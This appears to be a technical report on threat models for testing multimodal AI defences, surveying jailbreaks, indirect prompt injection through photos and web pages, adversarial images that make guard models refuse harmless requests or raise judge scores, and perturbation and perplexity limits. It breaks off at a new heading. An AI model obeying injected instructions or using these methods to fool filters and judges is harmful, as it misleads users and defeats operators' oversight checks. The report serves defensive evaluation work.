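# Threat models for evaluating defences of multimodal AI systems against adversarial inputs

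## What a threat model does in a defence evaluation

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can do. Anyone who tests a defence for an AI system needs one. A defence here means any measure against misbehaviour under attack, such as extra training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or standing instructions to the model. The systems in this report are multimodal, which means they take in or produce images, audio or video as well as text.

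A company's claim that its filter blocks 99% of attacks means very little until the company specifies the attacker and which attacks it counted. Schulhoff complains in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that testers usually run a fixed set of prompts through such a filter and count how many get past, although those prompts were written to beat other models. A high score on old prompts doesn't show how well the filter would stop an attacker who sends a new picture after every refusal. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in a hundred tries would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real tries are not independent, and an attacker who learns from refusals should do better than that.

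### The parts of a threat model

An adversarial input is any text, image, audio or video that an attacker has designed to make the system misbehave, whether or not it looks altered. Some definitions are narrower. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an "adversarial example" as a modified sample that causes misclassification or misbehaviour. That definition suits a photograph with faint noise added, but is less suited to a screenshot that the attacker made from scratch, since there is no original to modify.

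*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the classical account of threat models for machine learning. In this account, a threat model is part of the defence and specifies the conditions under which the defence should hold and exactly what the defence guarantees. It usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Attackers' goals vary. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, attackers mainly want a malicious program to pass as harmless, and may have no interest in the opposite error.

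An attacker's knowledge depends largely on the access level, meaning what the attacker can see of the system. White-box access covers everything, including the model's parameters; black-box access covers only inputs and outputs; grey-box access lies in between. Black-box access varies, since some services return probabilities with the answer and some limit the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle.

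Capabilities are what the attacker may do, and a threat model has to limit them somehow. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's parameters, plant a backdoor during training, or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. No input filter can stop the first two, and in the third case "dog" is the correct answer.

Carlini and colleagues' main argument for specifying a threat model is that, in any science, some experiment must be able to contradict a claim. Without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a critic gets past the 99% filter on the hundredth try, for example, the company can reply that real users give up sooner. If the critic then optimises an image against a copy of the model, the company can reply that outsiders have no copy. The announcement doesn't rule out these replies, so no experiment can count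 against it. If "attacks" instead includes everything, even rewriting the model's parameters, the claim can be refuted without running a test.

### Two measures of robustness, and why both are estimates

Once the limits on an attacker are precise, robustness can be expressed mathematically. Let *x* be an input with correct label *y*, *f* the model, and *x′* the attacker's altered version of *x*. The distance *D*(*x*, *x′*) measures how much the attacker changed the input. The loss *L* increases as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation budget ε limits how far the attacker may alter an input. A common budget for images is 8/255, which allows each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8.

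The first measure that Carlini and colleagues give is the worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

In words: for each input, find the permitted alteration that does the most damage, note the loss, and average over inputs drawn from the distribution 𝒳. The second measure is the average minimum distance to a successful attack:

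$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of altered inputs that succeed, such as those with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* or those that the model gives a target label *t*. The evaluator finds the smallest change that works for each input, then averages the sizes of these changes. A robust model has a low value on the first measure and a high value on the second.

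Both formulas require a search over every permitted input, which is impossible for a realistic model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. With a budget of 8/255, each can take up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted images has about 185,000 digits. Average performance is much easier to measure because a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough, but random samples are nearly useless for finding a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may well find one.

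In practice, evaluators run an attack algorithm and report the worst input it finds. Any error in this estimate favours the defence, because the true worst case is at least as bad as anything the algorithm found, and the true minimum distance is no larger than the one it measured. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works. A failed attack doesn't show whether the defence is sound or the attack was badly run, and they warn that attacks very often fail because of correctable errors by the tester. Mathematical proof avoids this problem, but the proofs available when they wrote covered only specific sets of inputs and usually required a network built for the purpose.

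The best-known demonstration, a year older, is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. The defences' designers had claimed, without proof, that they withstood white-box attackers. Attack algorithms normally follow the gradient, the set of slopes that shows which way to change each pixel. Seven of the nine defences left the algorithm without usable slopes, so it could not find the adversarial images that still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing slopes and broke six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9% when each defence was used without additional adversarial training. They broke the seventh partly, cutting its accuracy to 55%.

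They also list signs of a faulty attack, which are useful to anyone reporting a negative result. A larger budget should raise the success rate, and with no limit on the budget the attack should succeed every time. An attack that fails either test needs fixing. If an evaluator shows that an attack succeeds without limits, readers have more reason to trust the result when the same attack fails within them.

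Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the threat model its designers had stated, and Carlini and colleagues make this a general rule. The L₂ norm, for example, measures the overall size of a change as the square root of the summed squares. If a defence claims to resist changes with an L₂ norm of at most 1.5, an attack breaks that claim only if it stays within that limit. An attack that instead keeps its L∞ norm (the largest change to any single value) below 0.1 may be important research, and may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove the claim.

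The rule has a loophole, because a defender can protect a claim from refutation by making it narrow. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask that a defence with a security purpose have a threat model that realistically describes some attacker. Testing can settle whether a defence holds within its threat model, but deciding whether that model resembles anyone who will actually attack the product takes judgement and is probably harder.

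### From image classifiers to multimodal assistants

Those formulas assume a classifier with a single task. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that general-purpose language models fit this framework badly. A chat assistant has no single task and so no correct label. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever input led to it, so researchers rarely set a budget on the input, though this choice is debatable. A person or another model must also judge whether an answer is harmful. As a result, *y*, ε and *L* in the first formula no longer have a clear meaning. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automatic attacks on language models are weaker than human ones, so current tests overestimate robustness.

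Rando and colleagues argue that forbidden knowledge takes many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking subquestions. This is their answer to the opposite view, that an assistant's task may be simpler than a classifier's because an assistant only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must give the right label in each one. Their answer seems right, and it does not weaken the argument from falsifiability. The new threat model often needs a sentence where the old one had a number, but that sentence must still be exact enough for an experiment to contradict it.

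Images and sound add to what that sentence must cover because of how a model takes them in. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An encoder, a neural network specialised in one kind of input, turns the image or sound into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content. A fusion step combines these with the embeddings of the text, and the language model generates its answer from the result. The paper gives each kind of input its own perturbation and its own budget, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. An evaluator who relies on budgets therefore has to set several, in units that cannot be compared, such as colour steps for a picture and amplitude for a recording.

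Pixels and sound waves are continuous, or close to it, so an attack algorithm can compute gradients back to the input and adjust it by tiny amounts. Text consists of discrete units, and Rando and colleagues report that gradient methods work much less well on it. Testing a multimodal product with text alone may therefore leave out the input on which attack algorithms are strongest. Many encoders also began as separate models trained on one kind of data, and their weaknesses carry over to the larger system. An attacker with a copy of a similar encoder can prepare a transfer attack, which is built on one model and used against another.

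Having several entry points also makes it harder to know what a test has covered. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that an attacker may need to control only one of the inputs, may target the internal steps that align and combine them, and may send inputs that are harmless separately but harmful together. A filter that checks the picture and the text one at a time can miss the last kind. Attacks can also alter several inputs at once, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that defences that consider changes to only one are unlikely to be robust. Most of the evidence concerns images or video, which feature in 58 of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, while only 9 involve audio.

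### The deployed system and the attacker's position

The system under test is the model together with the prompts, filters, tools and interface it is deployed with, in a named version. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk, because an app may compress an uploaded photograph before the encoder receives it and so erase a faint perturbation, or a filter may stop an answer that the model has already written. It can also understate the risk, because the product may give the model an email tool that turns a bad answer into a sent message. The version matters because, as Rando and colleagues point out, companies update closed systems without notice, and a tester may not know which version they attacked.

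Deployment also determines who can reach the model. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence in a web page or a picture can therefore act as a command, even when the user did not write it. A threat model therefore needs a separate entry for the attacker position, which is where the attacker stands relative to the system.

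In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to obtain output or actions that the developer forbids. For example, a user uploads an image that contains a forbidden request as drawn text and types a harmless question with it, hoping that the safety training covers typed text better than pictures. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in content that the system processes for someone else, and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an assistant built into an email program that processes a stranger's message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to the stranger. In a multimodal version, the instruction could be in an attached picture.

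Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different tests. A jailbreaker reads every reply and can use it to revise the next attempt. An attacker who plants an injection usually does not choose the user's question and may never see the reply. The criteria for success also differ, since an injection meant to steal emails has worked once the emails leave the account, whatever the assistant's reply says.

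*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the attacker's position, goal and access level in a threat model only a few lines long. The attacker is a malicious user who sends prompts and receives responses but has no access to the model's parameters. The conversation may run over several turns, each consisting of one message from the attacker and the system's reply. Each turn pairs a new question with the same adversarial image, and the earlier exchanges stay in the history. The attacker's goal is to get a forbidden response at turn *i*. To apply this threat model to a product, a tester would still have to set a maximum for *i* and decide how many new conversations the attacker may start.

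Such choices directly affect the headline result, the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker meets their goal, and a report must specify which. An attempt is one complete try at that goal, over one or more turns. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 200 forbidden requests and succeeds exactly once on 100 of them. The rate is 2.5% by attempts and 50% by requests. Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers do not share assumptions and methods.

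A usable threat model for a multimodal system needs entries in seven fields. Filling in all seven for one named system instantiates the threat model. The right-hand column below does this roughly for an invented chat assistant that accepts photographs. With those entries, "blocks 99%" could mean that the attacker failed on 198 of the 200 requests, and a critic who succeeds on one more within the same limits has refuted the claim.

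| Field | What it fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | User, or third party whose content the system reads or hears | A registered user of the app |
| Goal | The output or action the attacker wants | A useful answer to any of 200 forbidden requests |
| Input limits | What the attacker may send or alter, with any perturbation budget | Any text and one image per turn; no budget |
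| Knowledge | The access level, and what the attacker knows of the defence | Black-box access; knows how the filter works |
| Computing power | Hardware and time for preparing attacks | One rented graphics processor for a week |
| Interaction length | Turns, attempts and sessions, with anything the system remembers between them | Ten turns per attempt, 20 attempts per request, no memory |
| Success criterion | The rule that decides whether an attempt achieved the goal | Two human graders agree that the answer gives real help |

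## Identifying the attacker, the entry point and the harm

Suppose an online marketplace gives buyers a chat assistant. A buyer types a question, uploads a photo of a second-hand bicycle and gives the address of the seller's web page, which the assistant reads. The assistant can answer the buyer and send messages from the buyer's account. Even this small system takes input from people with opposed interests, and an evaluator has to identify them before choosing an attack.

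### Drawing the data flow

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends at least a data-flow diagram showing the people involved, the main components and the trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's. Here the boxes are the buyer, the web page, the software that prepares the photo, the model and the messaging tool, with an arrow for each movement of data. The evaluator writes beside each arrow into the model who decides what it carries, then names an attacker for every arrow the developer does not control.

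| Input | Who controls the content | Possible attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer | None, if the developer is honest |
| Typed question | The buyer | The buyer |
| Uploaded photo | The buyer picks the file, but someone else may have made it | The buyer or the seller |
| Web page | The seller, and anyone who can post a review there | The seller or a reviewer |

The photo is the easiest row to get wrong. The buyer uploads it, so a hasty evaluator will mark it as the buyer's, but the buyer may have saved it from the seller's page.

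*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of language models delivered as online services. It ranks the developer's instructions as the most privileged part of what a model reads, followed by the user's input and then third-party content. It also points out that nothing in current models enforces this ranking. A trust boundary inside the model's input therefore only specifies how the system should behave, and the test measures how far the system complies.

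Images and sound create a further difficulty because software often converts them to text before they reach the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a common assumption that this text is neutral and can be handled much like a user's prompt. It uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where one component accepts another's output without checking it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an instruction hidden in an image should not gain authority merely because a program has turned it into text, and that the text should keep a label showing where it came from. The converter should have its own box on the diagram, because if the label is lost there, the model receives the seller's words as if the buyer had typed them.

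Zhou and colleagues list other attackers, including a provider that misreports which model it runs, a supplier of tampered training data and an observer who infers other customers' prompts from response times. An evaluator testing adversarial inputs can leave these attackers out but should record the exclusion.

### One altered photo in three threat models

If someone alters a photo of a bicycle to mislead an AI model, the threat model depends on who altered the photo and where it enters the system.

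If the buyer altered the photo to make the assistant give forbidden advice, the attack is a jailbreak against the developer's rules, and the tester may design the photo and the typed question together.

If a seller alters a photo and a buyer uploads it in good faith, the buyer is the victim. If the photo carries instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. The tester then needs a set of ordinary buyers' questions that were not used to prepare the photo. The tester should also record whether the buyer still got a useful answer, since a defence that refuses every photo would stop this attack but make the product useless.

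In the third case, the seller submits the photo to an automated check that the marketplace runs on new listings, either a filter for banned goods or a judge that scores picture quality. The marketplace has fixed the question in advance, so the seller controls only the image, and the check returns a decision or a number. The marketplace loses if a banned item gets through, and honest sellers lose if a poor photo outranks theirs.

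A defence can work in one of these cases and be useless in the others. Training a model to prioritise the user's request over any text in a photo should help against the dishonest seller in the second case. It doesn't help against a dishonest buyer, or in the listing check, where there is no user request to protect. Zhou and colleagues observe that jailbreak and prompt injection researchers assume different attackers, so results from one field don't carry over to the other.

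One person can also hold two positions. A seller might open a buyer's account and try the photo on the assistant before posting it. The threat model should then allow the seller some queries to the system, even though the seller will never see the victim's conversation.

### Goals other than harmful text

Research on attacks covers a wider range of harms than public discussion of chatbots, which is mostly about forbidden answers. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 21 concern safety rules and jailbreaks, 20 concern wrong perception or otherwise incorrect output, 14 concern control over the model's instructions and tools, and 11 concern corrupting its training (one work falls into two categories).

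Microsoft advises teams to start from assets instead of attacks, and its list of assets includes user trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. The arrows leaving the model on the diagram help identify these assets. The answer goes to the buyer, so one harm is wrong perception, such as describing a cracked frame as sound. The messaging tool allows an unauthorised action, such as an offer the buyer never approved, and data theft if the message contains the buyer's home address. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which an altered image made a model call tools, such as one that manages a calendar, although the user had typed no such request.

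Denial of service is easier to overlook because the system produces no harmful output. An attacker can cause it by making replies very long and expensive, or by making a filter refuse legitimate requests. In Zhou and colleagues' review, 44.2% of the studies focus on the model's behaviour, while honest service, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 13.3%. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the reviewers only sampled the literature on behaviour but tried to collect all the studies in most other areas.

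### Photos that make a filter reject harmless requests

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied denial of service through a guard model, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main one. Their attacker alters ordinary pictures, such as landscapes and pet photos, and posts them publicly. When someone downloads one and uploads it with a harmless request, the guard refuses the request. The attacker has the guard's parameters but does not control the text submitted with the picture.

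The researchers sampled 100 harmless images from each of two standard collections and attacked four guard models, changing each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. Their method moves the image's embedding towards those of many unsafe pictures, so that the effect depends less on the accompanying words. For comparison, they ran an older method that tunes the image against a list of sample requests. They tested the altered images with those sample requests and with ten new requests per image of the kind real users might make.

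In tests on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, with the larger budget and the first image collection, the older method succeeded on 96.5% of the requests it had prepared for and 68.7% of realistic new ones. The new method's success rate fell less, from 98.9% to 82.8%. A tester who let the attacker know the user's text would have overstated the older attack's success rate by about 28 percentage points. Across the four guards, the new method succeeded on between 75.6% and 85.9% of realistic requests, and unaltered images set off a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. JPEG compression helped little, cutting the success rate on Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2% with the smaller budget.

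The attack hardly transfers, however. Images prepared for one guard fooled the other three between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service and does not want to disrupt their own filter. Low transfer also means the attacker has to know which guard the target uses and have a copy of it. The study is therefore weak evidence of danger to a marketplace with a private guard model, but a good reason for one that runs an unmodified open model to add false alarms to its threat model.

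### Photos that raise a judge's score

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the third case in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. Their judges are general-purpose models prompted to score how well an image matches a description or complies with a safety policy. The attacker knows the description or policy and the scoring procedure, but can change only the image. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, by contrast, the attacker does not know the text.

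The team tested six procedures for quality and five for safety, each with two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with 7 billion parameters. The quality tests used 750 pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3, and the main safety tests used 750 unsafe images. No colour value changed by more than 8 steps. The attack tunes the picture so that the model answers "Yes" to simple questions about its supposed content, and so that its internal representation resembles those of high-scoring pictures. A selection of the average scores, out of 100, shows how much the effect varies:

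| Judge and scoring procedure | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, one yes-or-no question on the match | 63.0 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, written critique with a rating | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, one yes-or-no question on the match | 75.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, written critique with a rating | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, rule-by-rule safety check | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, short safety prompt | 27.9 | 83.3 |
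| GPT-5, written critique, picture prepared on Qwen2.5-VL | 78.5 | 78.8 |

The three procedures Wang and colleagues tried on GPT-5 produced gains of 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points, which do not support their claim that transfer to commercial models is robust. Transfer within a model family was much stronger. On the yes-or-no question, pictures prepared on the small Qwen model raised the score given by a 32-billion-parameter version from 79.2 to 90.6. A marketplace should therefore assume that sellers can practise on any smaller public model from the same family as its judge.

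One study attacks a filter so that it rejects harmless pictures, and the other attacks a safety judge so that it passes harmful ones. A developer could reduce the second error by making the judge stricter, but this would probably increase the first. A test that counts only missed violations would show this change as an improvement, so a threat model for a filter should include both attacker goals.

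### Turning a goal into a success criterion

A tester cannot count "steals the buyer's data" without a rule for deciding which runs qualify. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for jailbreaks with three parts: a success criterion *s*, which scores each response to a harmful request as 1 or 0; a distribution of requests that the attacker might care about; and the conditions of the attack, such as resources and information. The tester cannot apply these parts directly, and so uses a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and a judge *J*, human or automatic, in place of *s*.

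When the attacker's goal is an action, the best check is usually the final state of the environment. After each run, the tester opens the buyer's outbox and counts the attack as successful if a message containing the home address went to anyone the buyer had not approved. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, tells testers to define the permitted response and any prohibited tool action for each case before the run. This stops the tester from changing the rule after seeing the results.

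Harmful advice and wrong descriptions leave no such trace, so someone has to read the output. Human graders with a written rule are the natural choice for a small test. For thousands of outputs, testers use a model as the judge, and its errors then enter the result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

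$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first system and counts 30% of failures as successes, while on the second it recognises 76% and miscounts 16%. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, although the two differ only in the judge's errors. Evaluators can correct the measured rates by having people label a sample of outputs from each system and using the labels to estimate both error rates.

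In a multimodal test, an altered photo may affect the judge as well as the assistant if the tester shows it to both. This follows from the work on judges above. It is safer not to show the judge the photo when the answer can be graded without it.

A loose criterion for a successful attack changes which threat the test measures. Suppose the seller's page tells the assistant to send the buyer's address, and the tester counts every reply that mentions this instruction as a success. The count will include replies that warn the buyer, so the test measures whether the assistant detected the text. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. Two clearly would not,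 and seven were borderline. A high success rate on those ten requests mostly measures how readily the assistant discusses a sensitive subject.

A paper can also measure success more loosely than it defines it. Shi and colleagues define success as a refusal whatever the user asks. But they use 100 images, so the share of images that succeed would be a whole percentage. A result such as 82.8% can hardly be that share, and is probably the share of image-and-request pairs that led to a refusal. This is a reasonable measure of how often users would meet a refusal, but fewer images would cause one every time.

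### Attacks across modalities, and where to put the defence

*SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on multimodal models and groups them by the information flow they disturb. Three flows concern the model itself: making predictions, learning from data, and leaking information about that data through outputs. The other three concern the surrounding system: actions, messages between agents, and memory. The diagram needs an extra arrow from memory back to the input, because what the assistant stores becomes an input later. The survey found that attacks on memory have so far concentrated on text.

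Some cross-modal attacks change the picture and the text together, so that each change strengthens the other. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, such an attack cut a model's accuracy at matching pictures with text to 6.6%. Compressing the picture and running a grammar checker over the text brought accuracy back to only about 50%. The researchers also tested a defence against forbidden requests written in the picture. Combining software that reads the words with a filter on the model's output reduced the attack's success rate to about 8%.

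They distinguish model-level defences, which clean the input or make the model more robust, from system-level ones, which filter outputs or restrict what the system may do. For images altered to cause jailbreaks, cleaning alone worked less well as the alterations grew, while cleaning plus an output filter left a success rate of at most 2.5%. Their theoretical argument for system-level defences borrows a formula from communications engineering:

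$$C = B\log_2(1 + S/N)$$

Here *C* is the rate at which an attacker can cause harm, *B* is the range of actions the system allows, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the attack relative to noise. Cleaning the input reduces *S*/*N*, which is inside a logarithm, so against a very strong attack a small reduction lowers *C* only slightly. Restricting actions reduces *B*, which multiplies everything else, so when *B* = 0 no attack does harm.

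This is more an analogy than a proof about real assistants, because the conclusion follows from the choice of formula and because setting *B* to zero would also leave the assistant unable to do anything useful. The practical point holds without the formula, since an assistant with no messaging tool cannot send the buyer's address in a message, whatever the photo contains.

Filters are a less certain case. In the survey's tests of prompt injection, which appear to have used only text, one filter based on a language model stopped nearly every attack but also flagged 69% of harmless inputs. A specially trained detector caught every attack with 1% false alarms. But these tests used ready-made attacks, a practice Schulhoff criticises. A filter that processes the seller's photo is also a model the seller can attack, as the false alarms in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* demonstrate. The filter therefore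 needs its own box on the diagram and its own attacker, whereas a fixed rule that limits who can receive messages never processes the photo.

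## Setting limits on what the attacker may change

The buyer and the seller in the marketplace example can both send the assistant a picture, but the seller has less freedom in choosing it. A seller's photo has to pass for a normal listing, or buyers will look elsewhere. A buyer who wants forbidden advice can upload a drawing, a screenshot or random noise. The input limits in a threat model should match those the real attacker faces. If they are tighter, a defence can pass the test but still fail in use.

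### Five kinds of limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers into five "action spaces" by the inputs available to them. These differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and what must still be true of the input once the attacker has finished.

| Action space | What the attacker may send | Example |
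|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | Someone at a photo agency alters a client's picture to mislead an AI captioning tool, and the client will compare the two versions |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops the video of a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright detector misses it |
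| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | A television advert contains sounds that a voice assistant treats as a command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer draws an image from scratch that evades a filter and still shows the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

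The photo agency example is invented. The others come from Gilmer and colleagues, who found no compelling case of a real product where the attacker needs an undetectable change. A change that is hard to notice often helps, since the attacker can deny the attack or use it for longer. But an attacker who can't hide the change can still alter the picture visibly or start from another one.

A visible alteration hurts the attacker only if somebody notices it and then does something the attacker doesn't want, such as deleting the file. So an evaluator should limit how noticeable an alteration can be only if someone will see or hear the input and act on it. The boxing fans see that the picture is badly cropped, but they want the stream to continue. In another of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, people banned from a site try to get past its face recognition cameras. Their disguise has to look like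 a real face only if guards patrol the entrance. The television advert needs to sound innocent only if someone is in the room and the assistant doesn't answer aloud, because a spoken confirmation would reveal the attack anyway.

The limit also depends on whether the person who sees the input can compare it with the original. A buyer who looks at a seller's photo has never seen an earlier version, so the photo only has to be non-suspicious. The tighter limit, indistinguishable change, applies only when the observer has the original, and such an observer could often have a computer compare the two files. This may partly explain why real examples of the tighter limit are so hard to find.

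When the buyer is the attacker, nobody else sees the picture before the assistant processes it. The buyer's request has to reach the model somehow, but the picture can look like anything.

### The perturbation budget for pixels

Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless counted well over fifty papers on defences that start from a randomly drawn input and allow only a small numerical change. For images the usual limit uses the L∞ norm:

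$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon$$

Here *i* runs over all the colour values in the picture. If a pixel's green value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, then with ε = 8/255 the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 can only move between 242 and 255, because the scale ends at 255.

A budget of 16/256 is 0.0625 of the full range, but the number of steps it allows depends on how the software scales colour values. If the software divides them by 255, the budget comes to 15.9 steps, so a green value of 120 can move by 15 whole steps, to anywhere from 105 to 135. If it divides by 256, the value can move by 16 steps, to anywhere from 104 to 136. One step will rarely change a result, but anyone repeating the test needs to know the scale as well as the fraction.

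The budget applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once. The budget is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change under any such norm. Pictures at the same L₂ distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously damaged. Whether a person spots a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to check.

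Small budgets remain the norm in newer work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that tests of this kind on agents that view web pages use budgets from 8/255 to 16/255, and that only one uses attacks optimised against the defence.

### Limits on area and on the number of changes

A patch limit restricts where the attacker may change an image, but not how much. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the attacker may use any colours inside it. This limit suits attacks that use a sticker on an object or one image within a web page. The threat model should state the patch's size and who chooses its position.

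If the limit is on the number of altered elements, the attacker can change elements that are not next to each other. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sets such a limit for each of several kinds of input. The attacker knows the whole model and may add, delete or modify up to *r*₁ elements of one input, *r*₂ of the next, and so on. An element can be a pixel or a short frame of audio, and the attacker may give it any value. Because the limit on each input is a count, there is no need to compare colour steps with loudness.

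The defence comes with a proof. It draws many random samples from the input, each with *kᵢ* of the *nᵢ* elements of input *i*, has the model label each sample, and takes the most common label. If the attacker modifies *rᵢ* elements of each input, the share of samples that contain no modified element is

$$q=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The attack can change the label only on the remaining share, 1 − *q*. At worst it takes all of these samples from the winning label and gives them all to the runner-up. Let *p*_A be the share of samples that vote for the winner before the attack and *p*_B the share for the runner-up. Leaving out small rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

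$$p_A-p_B\ge 2(1-q)$$

In an example with a picture of 50,176 pixels and a soundtrack of 100 audio frames, the defence samples 100 pixels and 5 audio frames each time, and the attacker modifies 100 pixels and 2 audio frames. The chance *q* that a sample contains nothing the attacker modified is about 0.82 × 0.90, or 0.74, so the winning label needs a lead of about 52 percentage points to be guaranteed. A vote of 80% to 20% is safe against every attack within the limit, but a vote of 70% to 30% carries no guarantee. In practice the defence estimates the vote shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

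Few defences offer a guarantee this exact. But this one requires a fixed set of labels to vote on, and its tests covered marking out roads in driving scenes and recognising emotions in video. A chat assistant writes free text, so there are no obvious votes to count. The 100 pixels in the example would also fit in a 10-by-10 square, much less than a user controls when they upload their own picture.

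### A limit on the naturalness of text

Text has no small steps like those of colour values, so some researchers limit how strange it may look. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measure this by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The probability of a token given the one before it is

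$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where *C* is the number of occurrences, with one added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of their seven pairs:

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The limit is set at 38,276 so that 99.9% of natural text passes. Because the formula takes an average, one improbable pair need not push a text over the limit. For example, six pairs with a probability of one in a thousand each and one pair with a probability of one in a billion give a perplexity of about 7,200, well within the limit.

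The team ran five published attacks against ten open models, first without the limit and then in versions adapted to it. PRS and GCG, the two attacks that search for effective token strings, failed under the limit in their unadapted forms. After adaptation, PRS succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without any limit, and GCG on 24%, compared with 28%. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, stayed at 13%. PRS and GCG can therefore succeed without the gibberish they normally produce, and testing only their unadapted versions would have made the limit look far more effective than it is.

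The effect varied by model. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the original PRS attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the collection, and adapting it lowered its success rate from 82% to 63%. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the original attack already used fairly natural pairs, and adapting it lowered the rate only from 97% to 96%.

Under the rule about observers, this limit belongs in a threat model only if the product has such a filter or a person reads the prompts. The limit also applies only to typed text.

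### Written instructions in a picture

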